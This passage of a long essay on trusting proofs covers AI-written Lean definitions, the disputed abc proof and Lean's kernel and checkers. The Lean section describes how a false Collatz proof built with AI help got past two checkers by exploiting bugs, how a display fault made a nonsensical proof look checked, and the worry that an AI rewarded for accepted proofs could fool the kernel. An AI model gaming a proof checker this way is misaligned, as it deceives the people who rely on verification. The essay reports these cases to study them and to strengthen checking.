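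The definitions are in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and review, following plans and review rules set by people. Its maintainers describe definitions formalised by AI as untrustworthy at first, and expect trust to grow as other results depend on them. Some evidence supports their caution. When Nie and colleagues had AI translate ten definitions and theorems into Lean, six translations were correct without review, nine after reviewers' feedback, and all ten after the system had improved its own review rules. The sample is small, but it suggests that a few thousand unread lines could easily contain a mistake.

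Buzzard nevertheless thinks there is good evidence that the statement is correct, and that "by far the strongest" is that Axiom's code proves it. Although a proof checker cannot check whether a statement is faithful, the proof is evidence of that here because the theorem is that a list is complete. Suppose someone wants to state that every prime number below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7, but types 9 instead of 7. The statement is now false, because 7 is missing from the list, so nobody can prove it. Similarly, if Tau Ceti's definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. Mathematicians have known since 1980 that the Monster exists, so the statement would be false and Axiom's agents could not have proved it, barring a fault in Lean.

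The argument does not protect against a list that includes too much. If someone types "2, 3, 5, 7 or 9", the statement is still true and easy to prove, although 9 does not belong. Likewise, if the definition of one of the infinite families included groups that are not simple, the theorem would be weaker than it should be, and the kernel would still accept the proof. So Buzzard's reasoning is strong evidence that no known group is missing, but weak evidence that the list contains nothing extra.

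One way to catch extra entries is to prove the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple. Johan Commelin suggested in the 2024 discussion that Lean users start with this half of the theorem. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, not yet including the Monster, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. Höhn wrote his own definitions, so someone would still have to prove that his groups are the same as Tau Ceti's, which would be a useful independent check.

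Even with both halves proved, someone would still have to read the definitions. If one family were defined as "any finite simple group", every finite simple group would be on the list, and everything on the list would be finite and simple, but mathematicians would learn nothing from the theorem. Mario Carneiro, another participant in the discussion, had seen milder versions of this trick, such as defining a sporadic group as the simple group with a certain number of elements. Commelin wanted people to write the statement even if AI wrote the proof. AI has now written both, and someone who knows group theory and Lean still has to read about 5,600 lines.

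## The abc conjecture: when the specialists disagree

In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted a proof of the abc conjecture. Number theorists disagree about whether it is correct, whereas group theorists agreed that their classification was right even while its proof had gaps. A journal published Mochizuki's proof in 2021, but few specialists outside his circle accept it, and two who reject it have named the step where they think it fails.

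David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the conjecture in 1985. It concerns two positive whole numbers, a and b, that have no common factor, and their sum, c. Multiplying together the distinct primes that divide a, b or c gives a number d. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330, which is much larger than c, as in most examples. But for 3 + 125 = 128, which is 3 + 5³ = 2⁷, d is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, and c is more than four times as large.

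There are infinitely many such exceptions. Every power of 9 gives one, starting with 1 + 8 = 9 and 1 + 80 = 81. The conjecture, as O'Neil (2012) states it in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, is that for every ε > 0, however small, only finitely many triples satisfy c > d^(1+ε). With ε = 0.4, for example, 128 still counts as an exception, because 30^1.4 is about 117, but if the conjecture is true, the list of such exceptions is finite.

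### Five years without a verdict

Mochizuki's proof takes up four long papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. He had a good reputation, and Conrad (2015), in *Notes on the Oxford IUT workshop by Brian Conrad*, calls him a remarkable and very careful mathematician. Conrad explains that the proof builds on much of Mochizuki's earlier work in anabelian geometry, a field that tries to reconstruct geometric objects from certain groups attached to them. Anyone who wanted to check the proof had to learn that work first. O'Neil objected that people who claim a proof must convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves.

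Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist in San Diego, lectured on one ingredient of Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) at an Oxford workshop in December 2015. He warned on the first slide of *The étale theta function of S. Mochizuki* (Kedlaya, 2015) that "no true understanding of IUT should be inferred". Mochizuki's institute, the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), held another workshop in July 2016. The organisers' *Brief report on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016* describes it as fruitful and counts 15 people who had also been at Oxford.

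At the end of 2017, Conrad wrote that only mathematicians in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for the proof, and that nobody else would claim to be confident in it, even off the record. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago said that mathematicians were very reluctant to call the proof wrong because they could not point to a definite error (both quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2018). An outsider who noticed only that nobody had refuted the proof would have been misled, since few people were in a position to refute it.

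### What Scholze and Stix found

Peter Scholze, a number theorist in Bonn, and Jakob Stix, a mathematician in Frankfurt, went to Kyoto in March 2018 to discuss the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They met on five days, and the timetable in Mochizuki's *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15 – 20, 2018* (2019) allows for roughly 25 hours of discussion. In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue the strategy. They placed the problem in the third paper's Corollary 3.12, on which the rest of the argument depends.

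A reader without the training can follow part of their objection. Each triple a + b = c gives rise to an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − a)(x + b). Let Q measure how large the numbers in the curve are, and let D be a quantity that depends on the primes involved. To prove the conjecture, Mochizuki has to show that D limits how large Q can be. Corollary 3.12 supplies this limit by means of an average over several terms. With three terms, and with smaller quantities left out, it reads:

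−Q ≤ [(D − Q) + (2D − 4Q) + (3D − 9Q)] ÷ 3

The right-hand side comes to 2D − 4.67Q. Moving the Qs to one side gives 3.67Q ≤ 2D, so Q is at most about 0.55 times D. Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning does not justify the 4 and the 9. Without them, the corollary reads:

−Q ≤ [(D − Q) + (2D − Q) + (3D − Q)] ÷ 3

Now the right-hand side is 2D − Q. The Qs cancel, leaving 0 ≤ 2D, which is true of every curve and puts no limit on Q.

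The 4 and the 9 come from powers of a number q. Mochizuki links two copies of the same mathematical setting so that q, q⁴ and q⁹ in one copy correspond to plain q in the other. The logarithm of q⁴ is four times the logarithm of q, so comparing sizes across the link requires a rule for translating one copy's number line into the other's. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of all the number lines involved and found only one consistent set of translations, in which the factors 4 and 9 disappear. If Mochizuki puts a factor of 4 back in somewhere, a number translated all the way round the diagram comes back four times as large, as if changing pounds into dollars and back had quadrupled the money.

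They raised this at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth, Mochizuki answered that the translations do agree if one allows for some "blurring". Scholze and Stix replied in their report that the blurring would have to be so large that the resulting inequality would be useless.

### Mochizuki's answer

In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) explains why he thinks the two copies must stay separate. His simplified version links them by raising numbers to a power, which preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, 2² × 3² equals (2 × 3)², but 2² + 3² is 13 and (2 + 3)² is 25. The copies therefore share multiplication but not addition, so nobody can simply merge them. He says his theory gives a way to reconstruct parts of both copies from what they share, with only a mild loss of precision.

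If this works, a bound follows quickly. Suppose a curve has size h, and the link multiplies sizes by 4. If the procedure shows that 4h and h are equal up to an error of at most 6, then 3h is at most 6, so h is at most 2. But if the error can be as large as 3h, the comparison only shows that 4h is at most 4h, which gives no bound. Mochizuki says the error is small, and Scholze and Stix disagree, so the proof depends on how much precision is lost between the copies.

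In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), Mochizuki calls his critics the "redundant copies school" because they regard the separate copies as unnecessary. He has a point, since Scholze and Stix admit that they simplified his theory radically. Their simplifications make the theorem on which Corollary 3.12 rests trivial, which could mean that they removed something the proof needs. They answer that Mochizuki accepted some of the simplifications in Kyoto and could not convince them that the others were illegitimate. They are also certain that the problem would remain if every detail were restored, but this is their judgement, and their ten-page report does not prove it. Mochizuki could refute it by identifying a step that works with separate copies and fails when they are merged, and explaining why in terms that other specialists accept.

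James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to share the critics' doubts. In the comments on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, Boyd compares the separate copies to a line of code with a syntax error. If the left half is on one computer and the right half is on another, neither computer will report the error. Mochizuki has denounced Boyd's account.

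### Publication in the author's own journal

Mochizuki is chief editor of *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, his institute's journal, which published the four papers in 2021. According to Fukui, the journal excluded Mochizuki and had a special committee make the decision, with Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa as co-chief editors. This dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the committee was still not independent of him, since two of his colleagues at the institute announced the decision in 2020.

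In *Latest on abc*, Woit (2020) considered it unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof of an important result while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. Scholze said his judgement had not changed. Woit later heard that the editors knew of the objections, had decided to publish anyway, and did not intend to release anything about how they had decided. In *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*, Woit (2020) wrote that they were in effect claiming to have convincing but confidential evidence that Scholze was wrong.

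Referee reports are normally confidential. This usually does little harm, because readers have no particular reason to doubt the paper. Here readers knew of a specific, public objection and needed the referees to answer it. In a review written after publication, quoted by a participant in the forum thread *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths*, Scholze repeated that the argument for Corollary 3.12 "is not a proof".

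Five years after publication, Mochizuki was still looking for a way to convince other mathematicians. His 2026 report on formalisation describes a vicious circle: they will not study the theory seriously until they are confident that it is correct, and they cannot understand its logic until they have studied it. He writes that Lean is the first technology he knows of that seems able to break this circle. He also complains that critics make accusations without any mathematical proof. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Woit writes that belief in the proof is confined to a small group in Kyoto and Nottingham.

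### Joshi's third position

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, thinks both sides are wrong. In March 2024 he posted his own proof of the conjecture, *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces IV* (Joshi, 2024), based on a theory that he says includes Mochizuki's as a special case. Mochizuki's argument requires many different versions of an arithmetic structure. Joshi says in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) that Mochizuki never adequately showed how to obtain more than one, so the proof is incomplete. In his account, Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that different versions cannot exist. Joshi claims to construct them from p-adic numbers, in which two numbers are close if a high power of a prime p divides their difference.

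Mochizuki and Scholze have both rejected Joshi's work. Woit reported in 2025 that every expert he had asked was pessimistic about it, and he hoped a reputable journal would find referees to go through it. Because Mochizuki and Scholze disagree about so much else, their agreement here should count for more than agreement between two allies. But both have a stake in the outcome, since if Joshi is right, they each made a serious mistake.

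### Attempts to settle it in Lean

A complete proof in a proof assistant would end the argument. The mathematician Timothy Chow, commenting on Woit's 2025 post, points out that a failed attempt to write one would not. If people try to formalise the proof and fail, Mochizuki can say that they did not understand it. A critic could formally refute the proof only by disproving the abc conjecture itself, and Chow doubts that anyone believes this is possible.

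Two groups were trying to formalize the proof in Lean in 2026. Mochizuki's own group plans five stages, beginning with the step to Corollary 3.12. In April he said the work was in the early, "skeletal" part of the first stage and the code was not yet ready for release. Mochizuki regards the logic of his theory as simple and wants to use Lean mainly to explain it to other people. His code covers the last part of a rearranged version of the disputed step and starts from an intermediate result that does not appear in the original papers. Even if Lean's kernel accepts the code, critics can still ask whether the intermediate result is true.

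The other group is Project LANA, based at ZEN University, an online university in Japan. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) lists five core members, who have ties to both sides. Fumiharu Kato leads Project LANA. Hoshi joined Mochizuki in the 2018 discussions, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the project that checked a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean. Kedlaya, who was cautious when he lectured in 2015, is also a member. The members had spent more than a year studying the theory at workshops in four countries.

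In July 2026 the project reported that many of its members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), Mochizuki's papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the same quantity must agree, or why one of several possible outputs of his procedure should match the input data. The project has suspended judgement because its members cannot tell whether they have found a gap or have not understood the theory deeply enough. They knew about Scholze and Stix's objection, so they did not find the difficulty entirely independently. But they had far more time than the week in Kyoto, and Mochizuki's collaborator was there to explain the theory.

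The conjecture may soon be settled another way. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and a colleague had proved it, along with many other results, using the company's AI, Claude. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) reports that he shared 41 Lean files. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) says these contained only the formal statements, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of every proof. The number theorist Daniel Litt expected the proofs to follow shortly. A proof by a different route would show that the conjecture is true, but not that Mochizuki had proved it. It would also rule out the only formal refutation Chow could imagine.

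### What an outsider could conclude, and when

A mathematician from another field could have applied Goldman's five kinds of evidence at any point in this history. For the first six years the arguments were no help, because outsiders could not read them. Since 2018 outsiders have been able to check that the inequality is empty without the 4 and the 9, but not whether Scholze and Stix describe the theory fairly. They can also watch how each side replies. In *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, Woit (2018) wrote that, in his non-expert opinion, Mochizuki did not seem to deal effectively with the objection. Mochizuki could be right and bad at explaining, as Levy's warning about debating skill suggests, but that excuse has become weaker the longer his collaborators have had to explain his work for him.

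The number of people on each side is a misleading guide to whether the proof is correct. Many of Mochizuki's supporters learned the theory from him or his close colleagues, so they could easily share his mistakes. Some people who attend the workshops are not supporters, and Boyd found that several care about the anabelian geometry and have little interest in abc. Most mathematicians who reject the proof have not studied it and are relying on Scholze and Stix. The opinions that matter are those of the few people who worked through the theory and were free to accept or reject the proof. Of these, Scholze, Stix and Joshi say that the published proof fails or is incomplete, although they disagree about why, and many of LANA's members are stuck at the same place.

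Outsiders cannot settle the dispute by comparing credentials, because both sides have strong ones. Scholze has a Fields Medal, and he and Stix describe one of Mochizuki's earlier theorems as striking. The journal's approval is a third-party assessment, but outsiders do not know who the referees were or how the referees answered the objection, so they cannot tell how likely the committee was to reject a flawed proof.

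Mochizuki has the most at stake because he spent many years on the theory and his institute's reputation is tied to it. Scholze and Stix stood to gain some prestige by finding an error in a famous proof, but they risked embarrassment if they were wrong. Stix has worked with people close to RIMS, which would normally give him a reason to be generous. These interests make the critics somewhat more credible, but they don't show that anyone was dishonest.

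Track records were the best evidence available in 2012, and they favoured Mochizuki, so a reasonable outsider would have taken the proof seriously and waited. Such disputes usually end quickly, judging by the experience of DL, a commenter on Woit's blog who has pointed out perhaps eight to ten errors in other people's papers over ten years. The authors typically insisted for a couple of days that DL had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap. A disagreement that lasts for years is therefore unusual, and it gives outsiders less reason to trust an author's assurance that critics have misunderstood.

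By the end of 2017 an outsider had good reason for doubt, because a correct proof would probably have convinced somebody outside Mochizuki's circle by then. Once the report became public in September 2018, the reasonable conclusion was that he probably had no proof. Publication in 2021 should have changed this very little, and anyone who began citing the conjecture as a theorem because of it was ignoring better evidence. LANA's July 2026 report somewhat strengthens the conclusion that he has no proof, although the project itself has not drawn it.

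### Why mathematicians accepted Perelman's proof

Mathematicians accepted Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture within a few years, although it was long and unfamiliar, as Mochizuki's papers were. The conjecture, from 1904, states that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, can be reshaped into a three-dimensional sphere without tearing or gluing. Perelman posted his proof online in three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal. Fukui describes how teams of other mathematicians then wrote long accounts that checked his arguments and filled in missing steps. The account by Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu is more than 300 pages long. One account led to a quarrel about credit, but the teams agreed that the proof worked. Perelman declined the Fields Medal in 2006 and the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize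 in 2010.

O'Neil's rule that authors must convince their readers does not explain the difference. Perelman left much of the explaining to other people, while Mochizuki has written hundreds of pages of surveys and replies. Nor does refereeing explain it, since only Mochizuki's proof had passed through a journal. (Fukui adds the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's community certified without a journal in a day.)

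Perelman used a method that other geometers already knew. Richard Hamilton had spent two decades developing Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing out a curved space, and Perelman overcame the obstacles that had stopped Hamilton. Several groups therefore had the training to read the preprints without first learning a new subject from him. Where Perelman had left out a step, they could supply it and show it to one another. Each team that wrote out the whole argument had a real chance of finding a fatal error. LANA's members set out to do something similar for Mochizuki's argument, and many of them could not get past Corollary 3.12.

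## Lean: who builds, funds and checks the program that checks proofs

Mochizuki and Project LANA are both using the proof assistant Lean to examine his disputed proof, but in 2000 hardly any mathematicians used proof assistants. Two Fields medallists, Vladimir Voevodsky and Peter Scholze, helped change that after coming to doubt proofs of their own.

### Two mathematicians who doubted their own proofs

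While lecturing in Princeton in 1999–2000, Voevodsky found that a key lemma was wrong in one of his papers, which was then about seven years old. Other mathematicians had studied and used the paper without noticing. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application. Another of his mistakes lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published at the start of the 1990s, but he could not say which step of their proof failed. Voevodsky believed until 2013 that the mistake was Simpson's. Meanwhile, other researchers avoided the theorem, and nobody challenged its authors.

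Looking back in 2014, Voevodsky blamed the weight mathematicians give to reputation. He wrote that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be right. By then he had started using Coq, the proof assistant Gonthier used for the four colour theorem. He spent his last years designing foundations for mathematics that would suit such programs.

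Scholze, the critic of Mochizuki's proof, wrote a post for Kevin Buzzard's blog in December 2020 asking Lean users to check a theorem of his own. He and Dustin Clausen had worked out the proof in 2019, as the basis for a new way of applying algebraic methods to the real numbers. He thought it might be his most important theorem, but he also thought that nobody else had dared to go through the details, and he still had some doubts. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led a group of volunteers who took up the request and called it the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They had checked the hardest part by the middle of 2021 and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. (The history in Lean FRO's *About* gives July 2021 as the completion date. The Lean FRO, short for Focused Research Organization, is the nonprofit that develops Lean.)

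The theorem was correct, but judging its proof required learning a new theory, and Scholze had not found a referee willing to do that. The volunteers could begin with small pieces because Lean's kernel would reject any piece that did not follow from the rest.

### From one library to 13 million lines

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 at Microsoft, and Hales credits him with persuading the company to make it open source. In 2017 Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It now contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines, from more than 700 contributors. Anyone writing a new proof can cite a theorem from the library instead of proving it again, so new projects get easier as the library grows. In June 2026 Lean FRO (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations of Lean's editing tools.

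AI sped this up suddenly. *What is the point of computers?* (Buzzard, 2022) was still discussing the idea that computers might soon help prove theorems in areas where they had never been useful. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. By May 2026 a group at Meta had formalised large parts of 26 textbooks.

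Mathematicians with no background in formalisation have started to use Lean too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes himself as probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in late 2025. A few months later, he and a colleague used AI to formalise two of their papers within a month. Taylor says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that the formal versions of his papers were right. This is encouraging because it means many more people could learn to read formal statements. But Taylor was reading statements of his own theorems, and already knew exactly what they ought to mean.

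On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, about five times as much as Mathlib contains.

Anthropic had asked Buzzard to look at the code. He writes on Xena that he put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to the large machine on which he succeeded.

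Buzzard checked Anthropic's claim on hardware that Anthropic supplied. This would be more worrying if his verdict were the only evidence, as a referee's often is. Cloud companies rent machines of that size by the hour, so someone with the code and a modest budget could repeat the check without Anthropic's help. But most mathematicians have never had to rent a large machine to check a proof, and presumably few will.

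### Buzzard's four questions

Two months later Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a theorem, especially if AI wrote the code. He wanted to answer both people who think that any theorem with Lean code must be correct and people who think that a bug in Lean that summer had made its checks nearly worthless.

He starts by asking whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. His example is a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

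For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is properly written. Nobody could prove it, so in this case the mistake would be found as soon as someone tried. But an AI system told to settle the statement could disprove it in one line, and anyone who had not read the definition might conclude that Wiles was wrong.

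A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the zero, but some statements need far more reading. Google DeepMind keeps a collection of conjectures written in Lean, and someone has proposed adding the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. That statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long and relies only on definitions that Mathlib's reviewers checked long ago. A 13-million-line proof of it can therefore be easier to trust than a much shorter proof of something more technical.

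Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a project can compile without errors while leaving out the file that contains the main theorem, in which case Lean has not checked the proof.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises the other two questions as whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts it. Lean lets users add their own axioms, so someone could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. This is easy to catch if someone runs the built-in command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

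Artificial Wasteland, a website that presents 26 of its results as checked in Lean, applied the four questions to its own files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the site also overstated what the files proved, which none of the six kernels could have detected. This is one small site reporting on itself, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

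### How a false proof passed two checkers

The bug that Buzzard's sceptics had in mind came to light in July 2026. It involved the Collatz conjecture, which is that you will eventually reach 1 if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Nobody has found a starting number that fails to reach 1.

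On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI help. Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, though the copy used was a week out of date. But the disproof was invalid because it exploited a mistake in the kernel's code, which failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, anyone could have used the same mistake to "prove" any statement.

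Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar's proof was built so that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that the kernel skipped. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, suggested instead that AI models had recently become good enough to find both bugs.

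Two independent checkers are very unlikely to miss the same honest mistake, but someone looking for weaknesses can find one bug in each checker and write a proof that uses both. Adding a second checker therefore protects much better against accidents than against people or AI systems trying to get a false proof accepted.

Nanoda still made it harder to get a false proof accepted. Getting past it took a second bug, and the attempt would have failed if the user had installed the latest version. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had exactly the same bug as the official kernel, because he had copied the design of that part from it. A false proof that got past the kernel would have got past lean4lean with no extra work.

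Lean's developers posted a repair an hour after Gopinathan's report, and Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. The notice that came with the repair, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), acknowledged that the bug could also defeat Comparator, the developers' recommended tool for checking proofs that might be dishonest. Only a specially written program could exploit the bug, so it gives no reason to doubt proofs that mathematicians had written in the ordinary way. It matters more for AI-written proofs, because an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find it easier to fool the kernel than to prove the theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being told to, though he has seen publicity stunts that made it look that way.

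### The bug hunt

Other bugs turned up before and after the Collatz incident, and AI helped find most of them. Three days before Kumar published his file, the Lean FRO fixed a different kernel bug. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with finding it. After the incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, a former member of Lean's development team, searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six fixes that resulted. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the six bugs as soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a false theorem, and a fourth as a possible soundness bug. One of the three could also get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

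The software around the kernel was also a weak point. On 9 September, five days after Anthropic's announcement, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a tiny file in which Lean displayed check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Ilunga, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The fault was in a text-handling routine, and the developers have since repaired it. Keeping the kernel small does not protect against faults in the surrounding software that make a bad proof look checked.

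People are finding more bugs in Lean because anyone with a good AI model can now search for weaknesses that once took an expert weeks to find. A program usually looks worse in the months when people first search it seriously, so these bugs don't necessarily mean that Lean was never reliable. According to Breitner, Lean's users had found very few such bugs in earlier years. None of the bugs found in 2026 is known to have affected a theorem that mathematicians were relying on.

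### Is a second checker worth having?

Two days after the repair, Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, published *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. In the Collatz case, the checker nanoda had also accepted the false proof.

Paulson's complaint stems from Lean's design. Lean stores a complete record of every proof, called a proof object, so that other programs can check it. Lean FRO's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents this as an important advantage, because a separate process or even another machine can repeat the check. Paulson compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down, and then finding that the spare doesn't start either. Isabelle and HOL Light (the system Hales used for most of Flyspeck) normally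 don't keep proof objects. They can create a theorem only by applying the kernel's rules, so once the theorem exists there is nothing left to check.

Paulson also thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for defining new kinds of data, and the Collatz bug was in one of those rules. In Isabelle and HOL Light, people derive the same definitions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. This takes far more work, but a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light or a related system to anyone who cares most about soundness. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, though he admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and says he would not be surprised by another.

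De Moura took the opposite view of nanoda two days later. He said independent checking "still works", because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He also reported that nanoda caught every fault that Selsam's search had found.

This answers part of Paulson's objection. Selsam's faults show that a separately written checker can reject proofs that the kernel would have accepted. They are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, since nobody had designed those proofs to get past nanoda. Paulson's point that proof objects are a burden has become stronger as AI-written proofs have grown. De Moura wrote in October that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. People are also least likely to read those projects, so a second checker would be most useful there.

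### Checkers that come with a proof

Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years, but his proof did not yet cover the part of the kernel that had failed. Breitner had taken leave from July because his first child was due in September, but he kept working on Lean. On 30 July he described to Claude a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. He gave this up after some weeks because it was too slow, but part of it proved useful in a second attempt.

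The result was con-leche, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls the first kernel for Lean that is both written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's "heavy supervision". Roughly, the proof shows that one can interpret everything con-leche accepts as a true statement about sets, so if con-leche accepted a contradiction, set theory would contain one too. Con-leche is also fast, and can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

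A proof about a program may not rule out errors in the compiler, the software that turns the program into machine instructions. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler fault could make both checkers accept an invalid proof only if it had the same effect in two unrelated compilers, which de Moura considers very unlikely. Since October 2026, Lean has come with four extra checkers, which users can run with a single command.

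| Checker | Who wrote it | Is there a proof that it works? | The false Collatz proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers | No | Accepted it until the repair |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | No | Accepted by a version one week out of date |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Unfinished in October 2026 | Had the same bug as the official kernel |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Yes, assuming set theory is consistent | Did not exist yet |
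| con-ron | AI translation of con-leche, directed by Breitner | Yes, that it follows con-leche's method | Did not exist yet |

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, which is somewhat circular because doubts about that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. But a kernel bug would matter here only if the proof happened to exploit it, and anyone who suspects that can run the proof through nanoda.

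Some people may also dislike that Claude wrote con-leche. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof that he had found with Claude, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche among other tools, so Claude had helped produce both the proof and one of the “checkers”. This would be a serious conflict of interest for a human referee, but users do not have to take con-leche's result on trust. They can examine its consistency proof or use a checker that Claude had no part in writing. The conflict would become serious if the older checkers fell out of use, for example because they could not handle very large proofs.

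### Who looks after the kernel and the library

Very few people change the kernel. In his October post, de Moura names Arthur Adjedj, who is writing a series of changes to simplify it, and Breitner, who reviews them. Breitner also makes the matching changes to con-leche and repairs its consistency proof. If he misunderstood what the kernel ought to accept, both programs could contain the same mistake, although the consistency proof should expose any mistake that led to a contradiction. Many more people can look for faults, since the code is public. Anyone can also submit a checker to the Kernel Arena, a public site for comparing checkers, where a disagreement about a proof means that at least one checker has a bug. The site had 36 checkers by December.

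Mathlib depends on a larger group. Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* listed 28 people in June 2026 who could give final approval to a change. Lean community's *Mathlib reviewers* listed 44 who could recommend changes for approval. Since 26 people were on both lists, 46 people in all had one of these roles. Their judgement matters more for definitions than for proofs, because the kernel checks the proofs, while a wrong definition would affect every theorem that used it.

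Existing maintainers invite new ones, who serve for two years and can expect renewal if they stay active. Eighteen of the 28 work only at universities or research institutes, three work for the Lean FRO, and five work for the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library. The other two work for AI companies that build systems to prove theorems in Lean. Eric Wieser is on Google DeepMind's AlphaProof team, and Yury Kudryashov is at Harmonic, a start-up whose system is called Aristotle.

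Two people out of 28 could not push through a bad definition without the others noticing, and they have no obvious reason to try. A shortage of time seems a more likely problem than a conflict of interest. Mathlib grew to 2.5 million lines in nine years, or about 280,000 lines a year. At that average pace, reviewing code the length of Anthropic's Fermat proof would take about 47 years.

### Who pays for Lean

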